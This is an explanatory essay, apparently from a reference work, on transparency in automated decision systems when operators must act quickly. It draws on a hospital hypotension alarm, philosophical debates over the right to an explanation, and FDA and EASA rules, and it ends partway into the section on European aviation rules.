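# Transparency of automated decision systems when operators must act quickly

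## What transparency means for a decision system, and why speed makes it difficult

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a situation into a decision, or into advice for a person who decides. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, and armed forces use them to identify and intercept missiles. A system is transparent when the people who need true, usable information about it can get it, whether before, during or after a decision. Transparency is hardest to provide when the person in charge has only seconds or minutes to act, because information they have no time to read does little to help them decide.

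One example is a blood-pressure alarm that hospitals can already buy. Suppose an intensive care nurse is looking after a man who had heart surgery that morning. A thin tube in an artery tracks his blood pressure, and a monitor converts the pressure wave into a score from 0 to 100, the Hypotension Prediction Index. For this device, hypotension (low blood pressure) is a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury for at least a minute. The man's pressure is 72, which is acceptable, but then the score passes 85, a tone sounds and a light flickers. The nurse can start treatment, call a doctor or wait.

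*Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* (Tol, Terwindt and colleagues, 2024) measured how long such a nurse has. The researchers recorded the index in 282 patients breathing without a ventilator, most of them in intensive care, with the screen covered so that the alarm could not change the treatment. The median time from alert to low pressure was 160 seconds, and in a quarter of cases it was a minute or less. *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the same alarm in the operating theatre, in which anaesthetists were asked to respond "preferably within 2 min".

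The nurse in this scene is the operator, the person who must act on, override or ignore the system's output. The patient is the affected person, the one subject to the decision. The designers are the people and firms that build, test and describe the system, here mainly the manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences. The patient may be asleep, the nurse sees a number, and the company has the formula and the data behind it. Whether the company owes the nurse and the patient an explanation of the formula and data is an ethical question, and the answer may differ between them.

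The nurse also faces a time-critical decision, meaning one in which delay causes harm within the time an operator would need to check the advice. Much hospital monitoring allows more time. On ordinary wards, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), worsening vital signs are often present about 24 hours before a patient dies or moves to intensive care, which leaves time to read the chart and ask a colleague.

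### Systems that advise and systems that act

The alarm is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends an action or assessment for a person to accept or reject. Such systems have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Engineers say the person is "in the loop" because nothing happens until that person approves the recommendation.

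Other systems act unless a human supervisor, described as "on the loop", stops them. The usual argument for this arrangement is speed, because a crew cannot approve each shot when many missiles arrive at once. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons allowed human-supervised weapons to defend staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to select humans as targets.

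A system may also act alone, with nobody able to intervene, as when an autonomous weapon flies beyond radio range. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a milder case, in which software on hospital wards summoned the emergency team by itself but the people who arrived still chose the treatment. Deaths were lower with the automatic calls, though this association does not prove that the calls were the cause.

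Official definitions do not match these categories neatly. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It therefore includes weapons both with and without a supervisor. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that people routinely conflate the categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

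The same error has different consequences in a system that advises and one that acts alone. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a detector that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the detector only advises, a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. Inside an autonomous weapon, the same mistake can become an attack. The operator of an advisory system can use information at the moment of decision, but when a system acts alone, information is useful before someone switches it on and after it has acted. Supervision falls in between, because a person on the loop has the authority to intervene but may lack the ability. Wood and Rebera give the example of high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough.

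### How a trained model produces an output

In older decision-support software, a person wrote the rules, and another person could in principle read them. Machine-learning systems are instead trained on examples. The developers of the blood-pressure index used recordings from 1,334 patients that showed whether hypotension had followed. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports that they calculated more than 2.6 million candidate measurements from the shape of the pressure wave and that the finished model uses 23 of them.

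What the model does with those 23 numbers is fairly simple. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, describe it as logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In its usual form, the method multiplies each measurement *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 100:

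*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₃*x*₂₃

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 50, and a total of about 1.73 gives 85. Training adjusts the weights until high scores tend to go with the recordings in which pressure fell. The final weights are the ones that best fit the examples, and nobody chooses the weight for each feature of the wave.

A neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, processes data in many layers, each performing a similar step on the outputs of the one before. It may have millions or billions of numerical weights. An engineer can print out every weight, but the printout may not reveal what the network has learned, because a pattern such as "tank" or "tumour" can be spread over many of them. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even the people who program such a network cannot really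 tell which patterns in the data it relies on.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person if that person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Müller notes that a decision system is often opaque to the people it affects, and that with machine learning it is typically opaque to experts too. The standard account of the sources of opacity is a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, who traced it to secrecy, lack of expertise and the scale of the model.

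Secrecy is deliberate, as when a firm protects its product or a state protects its weapons. Tol and colleagues call the blood-pressure index a "black box" because its calculations are proprietary and outsiders do not know its variables. The secrecy matters to them in practice because some of the other readings on the same monitor are unreliable in patients who breathe without a ventilator, and publishing the features behind the index would help researchers work out which variables doctors can still use to guide treatment.

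Even if the company published everything, lack of expertise would still be a barrier. A list of 23 features and their weights means little to someone without training in statistics, which a nurse has no particular reason to have. Teaching or a plain description can help.

Wood and Rebera, building on Burrell, observe that even a specialist who could understand a model in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections to examine. Developers may also retrain the model every few weeks, replacing each version before anyone has finished reviewing it. Wood and Rebera also argue that some systems, including virtually all models trained on large datasets, are opaque in principle to both users and developers. A model's size alone does not support this stronger claim, because better tools may make it possible to trace what nobody can trace today.

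Distinguishing these sources of opacity is useful because they have different remedies. The blood-pressure index has few inputs and a well-understood form, so secrecy is largely what keeps an outside statistician from understanding it, and a regulator or a hospital's purchasing contract could end that secrecy. Disclosing a large neural network's weights would help the statistician much less. Time pressure can make any of these systems opaque to its operator, since a nurse with 160 seconds cannot work through even a short published formula.

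### Explanation, interpretability and traceability

Transparency is broader than explanation because it includes information that isn't about any single output. For example, Wijnberge and colleagues followed the index's product documentation in excluding patients with heart failure, severe narrowing of the aortic valve or severely irregular heartbeats from their trial. Those exclusions are part of the system's operating limits, the stated conditions within which it has been shown to work, and a nurse can learn them months before any alarm sounds.

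An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* (2023) describes Prescience, an operating-theatre system that predicts dangerously low blood oxygen and displays, with each warning, the risk factors that contributed to it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and an unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible. Other information can also easily be mistaken for an explanation. The monitor in the blood-pressure trial, for example, has a second screen with readings such as the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels. These help an anaesthetist work out why the patient's pressure might fall, but they do not show why the score rose.

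A system is interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, without a separate explanation. The National Early Warning Score 2, which hospitals across NHS England use for adult patients, is interpretable. Experts chose the vital signs, each abnormal reading adds points, and a nurse can total them by hand. Being interpretable does not make the score accurate, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that it produces many false positives.

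Traceability means that records allow someone to reconstruct what the system put out and how people responded. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* (2022), each alert went to a named nurse, and the software recorded when a member of staff acknowledged it. After 15 minutes without a response, the software sent a reminder, and after 30 minutes it alerted the senior nurse. An investigator could later establish who had received an alert and when, but none of this would help a nurse judge whether the alert was right.

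### Relying too much and too little

One of two mistakes an operator can make is overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. With the blood-pressure alarm, this means giving fluids or drugs, which have side effects, to a patient whose blood pressure would not have fallen. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which patients monitored with the index had more high blood pressure, probably because their doctors overtreated them.

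Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. In a pilot trial with 214 surgical patients, the alarm did not reduce hypotension. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* (2024) lists the possible reasons given by the trial's investigators: the warning time was short, the treatment scheme was complicated, or the anaesthetists ignored the alert. Only the last of these is underreliance, and only if the alert was correct. A better explanation of the alarm would not have helped an anaesthetist who believed it but ran out of time.

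Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. It can lead to overreliance, but either can occur without the other. If a nurse sees a steady pressure trace and a comfortable patient but treats only because the score is 90, that shows the bias, even if the pressure later falls. A nurse who had time to look only at the score may accept wrong advice without being biased.

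### Too little time to check, and dependence on the designer

To check the alarm, the nurse would have to look at the pressure trace, rule out a fault in the line, consider whether the patient is bleeding or has had too much sedative, and still leave time for a treatment to work. A more sensitive alarm would add little time. When Tol and colleagues lowered the threshold from 85 to 50, the median warning grew by only 20 seconds, while the share of uneventful periods without an alarm fell from 79% to 60%. The nurse also has more than one alarm to consider. In intensive-care patients on kidney-replacement treatment, *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026) found a median of 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false. Spending two minutes on each would take 82 minutes per hour, although several alarms may have belonged to the same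 episode.

An operator who cannot check an alert has to rely on what the designer and the testers have said, and for this alarm, estimates of how often it is right vary widely. Tol and colleagues found that 85% of alerts were right. Rellum and colleagues, who studied patients in surgery, found that 56% were right among alerts that open a pop-up screen after 40 seconds, and 31% among instant ones. Part of the gap arises because Tol and colleagues counted an alert as right if pressure fell at any time in the next 20 minutes, whereas Rellum and colleagues, in their main analysis, required the alert to stay on until the fall. Both methods are defensible, but a nurse who has heard "85%" and does not know how the researchers counted will trust the alarm more than one who has heard "31%".

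A deeper problem is that, according to Michard and colleagues, the developers used information about the outcome when they selected the training data, so the model mostly learned to track current blood pressure. In one study of 100 surgical patients, the correlation between score and pressure was 0.99, and a plain alarm set at a pressure of about 72 might work as well. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, still found about 16 fewer minutes of low pressure per patient when doctors used the index. But the first trial large enough to look for effects on patients' health, with more than 900 participants, found no reduction in kidney injury, other complications or deaths.

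A faithful explanation on the screen might have shown the nurse that the score closely followed the current pressure. It could not have shown how the developers chose their data, and the nurse could not have found that out in two minutes at a bedside. Operators therefore need designers to act in good faith, which means honestly trying to build, test and describe a system without hiding anything that would change how much operators rely on it. But the criticism of the index concerns a flaw in method, a mistake even honest developers can make, and it took outside researchers with their own patient data to show how closely the score mirrored the pressure.

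## Whether an explanation is owed, and to whom

The nurse, the patient and the outside researchers who studied the blood-pressure index could each claim that the manufacturer owes them an explanation, but for different reasons. What explanation each should get, and when, depends on the reason it is owed.

Writers on the ethics of automated decisions give four main reasons. An explanation can help someone catch an error. It can make it fair to hold the operator answerable for the result. It can be a way of respecting the affected person, and it can give that person the means to contest the decision. Most of these writers have loans, jobs, welfare payments or unhurried medical consultations in mind, where nobody comes to harm while waiting for an explanation. In a time-critical decision somebody may, so each reason needs a further test: does it call for an explanation that reaches the operator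 before acting, or would one given later, or to somebody else, do as well? (What the law requires is a separate question.)

### Catching errors

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the purpose of explanation is human control. Someone who knows which considerations led a system to its output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. To stop a particular wrong output from doing harm, the operator needs this knowledge before acting. For example, a nurse who gives drugs in response to an alarm, then learns two days later that a kinked line caused it, cannot take the drugs back.

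An operator can often catch an error without an explanation. Wood and Rebera imagine a guard who catches a detector's error by looking at the video for a few seconds, without learning why the detector raised the alarm.

Recurring errors call for an explanation more often, but the operator is rarely the best person to read it. In a case from 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was more accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment had kept them alive. The researchers chose a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. They could take as long as they needed to examine it, and no doctor had to spot the problem during an emergency.

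### Holding the operator answerable

If the patient comes to harm, someone will ask the nurse to account for treating him or for waiting. Some writers think it unfair to blame a person for relying on a machine that nobody could question, and worry that no one will then be responsible. Durán and Jongsma (2021) disagree in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. Doctors cannot fully explain how MRI scanners work, but hospitals still hold them responsible for how they use the scanners, because doctors understand and control the machines well enough.

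*Response to our reviewers* (2021) answers critics who asked how doctors should use automated decision systems. It says that, at a minimum, a physician should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure in question, and should understand the input data and their quality. It adds that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. Hospitals can teach all of this before a shift begins. During an emergency, fairness to a nurse depends more on having the authority and the time to refuse the system's advice.

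An explanation on the screen could make the nurse's position worse. Suppose the monitor lists six risk factors for ten seconds. An investigator could later say that the nurse was shown the reasons, although nobody could have weighed them against the patient's condition in that time.

### Respecting the affected person

Robbins would give the explanation to the user. A heat map showing which parts of a brain scan led to a diagnosis helps a physician but is probably useless to the patient. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh instead starts with the people affected by decisions. One example in Vredenburgh (2022), *The Right to Explanation*, is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to score schoolteachers. The city used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss, but the model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

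Vredenburgh says that such people have lost the ability to engage in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of telling decision-makers what matters to them when the rules are made, planning their own conduct by the rules, and getting mistakes corrected. In Vredenburgh's account, something useful is a right only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

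The cost condition matters most in an emergency. If the nurse had to read and understand an explanation before treating, the patient himself would suffer from the delay, and he could reasonably refuse it. He has a much better claim to an explanation before the operation. The hospital could tell him that a score above 85 sets off an alarm, and that it accepts some unnecessary treatment to miss fewer falls in blood pressure. Vredenburgh asks for about this level of explanation, with a general description of the rules and the main reasons for them. Experts would also help people use what they are told, free of charge, much as caseworkers help people through the welfare system.

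Advice can also contain value judgments that the patient would want to know about. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Neither doctor nor patient can tell what it assumes about tolerating pain or living longer, which they think may undermine informed consent. Durán and Jongsma had attributed this kind of problem to a lack of choice, which a system could ease by ranking several treatments, with their risks, for doctor and patient to discuss. That is a good answer for an oncology clinic, but an unconscious patient cannot discuss anything. The people who set the alarm's threshold make the choice for him, and they should be open with him about it while he is still awake.

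The argument from self-advocacy does not extend easily to war. Vredenburgh writes about institutions that people cannot avoid but whose rules they can learn, such as courts, employers and welfare offices. A civilian in a target area has no say in a foreign army's rules of engagement, probably cannot read them and has no practical way to appeal before a strike. The civilian's claim rests on the duty not to kill civilians by mistake, which is a reason to make sure errors are caught, even if someone else catches them.

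### Contesting a decision

When a decision must be made quickly, people contest it afterwards. A complaint cannot undo an injection or a missile launch, but it can lead to compensation, a corrected record or a different decision threshold for the next patient.

Often a general explanation is enough. Vredenburgh describes an Australian programme that sent people debt notices for welfare overpayments. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it overstated what seasonal workers earned in weeks when they had little or no work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without knowing anything more about how the software had handled their own case.

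Some disputes need more than this. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a person may accept all the facts in a decision but object to the reasoning, and that nobody can argue against reasoning they have not seen. An explanation of the particular output may then be necessary, but it can wait for days or weeks if the hospital has kept the input data and the software version it was running. Of the four reasons, only catching an error in the case at hand requires giving the operator information before they act, and that information need not be an explanation.

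### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some philosophers doubt that even this much is necessary. The ethicist Alex John London, whom Buijsman counts among the main critics of explainability, argued in 2019 that medicine has never required it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and experience showed that the drugs worked. Other treatments had convincing explanations but did great harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

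On London's view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses it could have made. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". London also reads the pneumonia case differently, arguing that the network was right about who was likely to die given the usual care, which was the only prediction its data could support. The mistake, on this reading, would be to use it to decide who needed care. London recommends stating exactly which task a system is for, testing it on that task in realistic conditions, and not using it for other tasks.

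Durán and Jongsma give the argument a more general form, which they call computational reliabilism. People may believe a system's results if the process behind them is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow it. Their definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier results were right only by luck)

The inequality does not specify how much greater the first probability must be, or how high it must be for a given use. The case for relying on a system therefore depends mostly on the evidence of its reliability. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds: checks of the software against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results depend on quirks of the model, its record of success and failure in use, and the judgment of experts.

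They also object to the usual alternative, in which engineers build a second program to explain the first. Users need some reason to think the explanation describes what the first program did, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect. Two legal and philosophical critiques raise related doubts. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that current methods often fail to meet the conditions that would make explainability a moral requirement. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that satisfying people's reasons for wanting explanations would require something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

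Durán and Jongsma, however, call reliability necessary but not sufficient for acting. In their example, an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both believe the algorithm, and neither would learn which course is better from an explanation of how it works.

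A more serious difficulty is that reliability is an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm is right for 96% of ordinary patients but only 50% of those with a rare heart rhythm, and that 2% of patients have the rhythm. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 95%. A nurse looking after someone with the rare rhythm has been told the alarm is 95% accurate, but for that patient it is right only half the time. London's insistence on testing for a specific task partly addresses this, if the testers report results for such groups separately and someone tells the nurse. But no trial can cover every combination of conditions that occurs on a ward.

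An accurate algorithm can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that judges how severe a cancer is, in a region where a toxic factory has been making people in one postcode seriously ill. When a scan is doubtful and the patient lives there, the algorithm rightly favours the more serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still favours that diagnosis for patients from the postcode. Surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have become dangerous, and the error is hard to notice because nobody can observe how a removed tumour would have developed. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. They add that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, since aspirin works the same way every year while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

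Durán and Jongsma reply to their critics that the list of evidence can be extended. One could add, for instance, a measure of the uncertainty of each result. This would help with the unusual patient, provided that the measure is reliable for unusual patients. It might not help with the factory, because the algorithm could report low uncertainty for a wrong result.

An explanation could help there, because a doctor who saw that the patient's postcode had raised the score, and who knew that the factory had shut, would discount the result. The case for explaining an output to the operator is strongest when the operator knows something about the present situation that the test data did not contain, and the explanation shows that it matters. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the operator has time to make the connection. In intensive care, a nurse who moved the patient's arm a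 minute ago may know that the pressure wave is distorted. A plain warning of poor signal quality would bring that to mind faster than a list of wave features.

### When a person stands between the system and the result

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but replies that a system's accuracy is still the wrong thing to measure, since a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they scored 53.9%, because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those using an 85% accurate system did worse than those using a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort when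 the advice was better.

These tasks are very different from an emergency, and they do not prove that explanations would have helped. Buijsman admits that the most common kinds of explanation, such as lists of the most influential inputs, have brought little or no improvement in experiments, although explanations designed to make checking easier have done better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes a more optimistic case for the common kinds, arguing that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

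Buijsman proposes using the system in ways that let a human explain the final decision without referring to the system's inner workings, and avoiding arrangements in which the system in effect decides and a human checks its answer. For example, the blood-pressure alarm could prompt the nurse to look at the patient, and the nurse could then give fluid because the surgical drain is filling with blood. The nurse can give that explanation in seconds, and it concerns the patient rather than the system.

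No such arrangement is possible when a system acts alone. Because no operator can make a mistake at the last step, the system's accuracy in testing is a better guide to the outcome than it is when the system only advises. But nobody is there to notice unusual cases, so the testing has to cover a wider range of situations.

### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins thinks that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it could cause, not on who or what makes it, so both sides have been asking the wrong question. A girl who hits her brother owes her father a reason, but she doesn't owe him one for suddenly starting to dance, even if he is curious. Robbins thinks requiring AI to be explicable in general is as absurd as requiring it of children.

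One of Robbins's examples is a time-critical program that listens to emergency calls and tells the call handler when the caller's voice patterns suggest a cardiac arrest. According to figures from 2018, it recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human call handlers, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins holds that the program cannot cause harm because, at worst, it misses an arrest that the handler would have missed anyway. Robbins therefore thinks people should judge it on its accuracy and not ask for an explanation.

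A program that warns emergency call handlers can still cause harm. A false alarm can send an ambulance to the wrong call, and a handler who has grown used to the program may listen less carefully when it gives no warning. Robbins concedes that it would be very hard to show that an algorithm carries no risk. Still, it helps to ask what a wrong output would lead to, because a false warning that makes a call handler ask one more question needs much less justification than one that makes a nurse inject a drug.

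Robbins argues that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. An explanation is useful only if a human can check that the considerations behind the output were acceptable, and to do that, the human must already know which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, Robbins argues, a programmer could write them into ordinary software, and machine learning would be unnecessary.

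The weak step in the argument is the one from knowing which considerations are acceptable to writing the program. An anaesthetist may know that the shape of the pressure wave is relevant and that the patient's surname is not, but not know how to weigh 23 features of the wave against one another. Machine learning is used to find those weights. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma. But Robbins is right that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot judge it. If the monitor showed that the fourth feature of the wave had raised the score, most nurses could not tell whether it should have.

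### Holding machines to a higher standard than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They worry that people demand unrealistic transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

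Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Someone who grants the first premise can still reject the second, because people and machines might both fall short of what a patient is entitled to. *Explanation and agency* (2022) takes roughly this position. It defends a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we do not understand, and finds no special reason for the right when a machine is involved.

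Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Some differences between algorithms and people could justify a higher standard. A doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, whereas a flawed model makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Véliz and colleagues also observe that how an algorithm works depends on us. Its makers could have built it differently, which isn't true of a doctor's brain.

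These differences concern how a system is built and how widely it is used, so they support more testing and disclosure before it goes into service, but not demanding an explanation during an emergency. Nobody asks an anaesthetist to justify an injection before giving it to a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Hospitals require a licence and training beforehand, and notes and an honest account afterwards. But an anaesthetist has one advantage over most software, which is that a colleague can ask "Why?" and hear "He's bleeding" a second later, and both can check the patient.

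### Trained judgment as a way of using opaque systems

Wood and Rebera accept that many systems will remain opaque and ask what sort of person could use them responsibly. Their answer, developed mainly for the military, draws on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle in which good conduct comes more from a well-trained character than from rules. An experienced officer sees what matters in a situation without consulting a list. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, but the officer may notice that the soldier is bathing, and hesitate. Wood and Rebera think that people can apply the same sensitivity to the system itself and learn when to rely on it.

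Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the operator of an automated system to a dog handler. Handlers cannot explain how a dog's brain works, but they know what the dog can do, how it behaves when unsure, and when to call it off. Wood chooses defence as the hardest case because time is short and soldiers often cannot ask anyone for help.

Wood and Rebera argue that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. Their exception depends on treating judgment as a resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. Suppose a commander can handle the threats she faces now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If simpler software and other officers cannot relieve her, she may give an opaque system a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, and save her judgment for other tasks. If she knows little about the system,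 she should confine it to a small area and a short period. She should not use it at all without at least a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

Wood and Rebera present character and judgment as an addition to technical safeguards and rules, and they grant that explanations can help a commander decide what limits to set. Their approach therefore depends on some transparency, but of a kind a commander can understand before the fighting starts.

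One part of the proposal fits emergencies badly. To prevent people from delegating too readily and losing their skills, Wood and Rebera say that anyone who has handed over a task should end the mission or the day with almost no judgment left, because otherwise they delegated unnecessarily. But a crew waiting for an attack that may come in the last hour of its watch needs to keep some in reserve. The commander must also estimate her own tiredness while she is tired, when such estimates are likely to be poor.

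The larger question is whether to trust intuition about an opaque system at all. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, published a joint article on when it can be relied on. They agreed that the setting must be regular enough to provide dependable cues, and that the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders and neonatal nurses can meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident in an intuition is no sign that it is sound.

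An operator may have enough practice and feedback to judge a situation well, but not to judge the machine. An intensive care nurse has seen thousands of patients and often finds out within minutes whether a worry was justified. The blood-pressure alarm also sounds often enough to give the nurse plenty of practice with it. But if the nurse treats the patient and his pressure holds steady, the nurse can't tell at the bedside whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. A nurse could therefore work with the alarm for years and form a firm but mistaken opinion of it.

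Air defence is harder still, because crews see few real attacks, an enemy has good reason to make each one look different, and the crew may not learn for some time what it hit. Simulators can supply practice and quick feedback, but only on situations their designers thought of. The dog handler also works with the same dog for years, whereas an officer who has learned how a model behaves cannot assume that it will behave the same way after developers retrain it. Until someone explains what has changed and gives the crew time to practise again, their intuition is still based on the old version.

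## What current rules require when time is short

A hospital can choose between London's and Buijsman's positions, but the manufacturer of the blood-pressure alarm has to satisfy a regulator. Most transparency rules do not mention shortage of time. The US medical device regulator and the European aviation regulator both address it, but in different ways.

### Medical software in the United States

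The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result. It must support a health professional's decision by making recommendations. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

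Congress wrote nothing about time into the fourth condition, and the FDA added it by interpretation. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Under this guidance, software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias because the clinician cannot properly consider other information. The clinician may then follow bad advice, or do nothing because no alert has sounded.

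A company whose software meets all four conditions can sell it without device review, but it must still inform clinicians about the software. The FDA recommends stating who the software is for, what data it needs and, in plain language, how the company developed and tested it. Each recommendation the software makes should also come with relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. The FDA's advice applies even if the algorithm is proprietary. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure by following practice guidelines, which a doctor choosing between those treatments has time to read.

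Software that fails a condition remains a device. For most devices that carry much risk, the company must satisfy the FDA before selling the product, so the agency's reviewers replace the clinician at the bedside as the main check on the software. This is close to what London recommends, with a regulator to enforce it. The blood-pressure index is a device in any case, because it analyses a pressure wave. The FDA allowed it onto the US market in 2018, in a new class of device. Manufacturers of devices in this class must describe the algorithm fully to the agency, validate it on independent data and report how often its predictions are right. Reviewers can spend months on questions that a nurse has no time to consider. They can also miss problems, and the criticism of the index's training data came after the FDA's decision.

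Oddly, the fourth condition produces the most openness towards clinicians when they are least hurried. Device labelling rules still apply to fast software, but the FDA does not require that clinicians be able to review the reasoning behind a device's advice. A kidney specialist who is not rushed may therefore learn more about a program than an intensive care nurse learns about an alarm. It is sensible to leave the reasoning off the nurse's screen, but harder to justify leaving it out of the manual, which the nurse could read before the shift.

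The FDA does not define "time-critical" or give a number of minutes. Some of its examples suggest a broad meaning. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It makes a similar distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on back pain after an accident. These examples illustrate the third condition, and the FDA does not say that lack of time explains the 24-hour case. If lack of time is the reason, the category is wider than it needs to be, because a day is usually long enough to check the advice. A definition based on how long checking takes would exclude many such programs.

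The vagueness also gives companies a reason to word their descriptions carefully. The exemption depends on a program's intended use, so a company might describe its program as a planning tool while expecting hospitals to use it in emergencies.

The statute is binding but the guidance is not, so a company may take a different approach if its software still enables independent review. The FDA says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether it does. In principle, a company could show that clinicians manage to review the advice in the four minutes they have, which would be better evidence than labeling the task as time-critical or not.

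### Cockpits and control towers in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. The fullest account of what it expects is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but companies seeking approval for a product can use it until formal rules exist.

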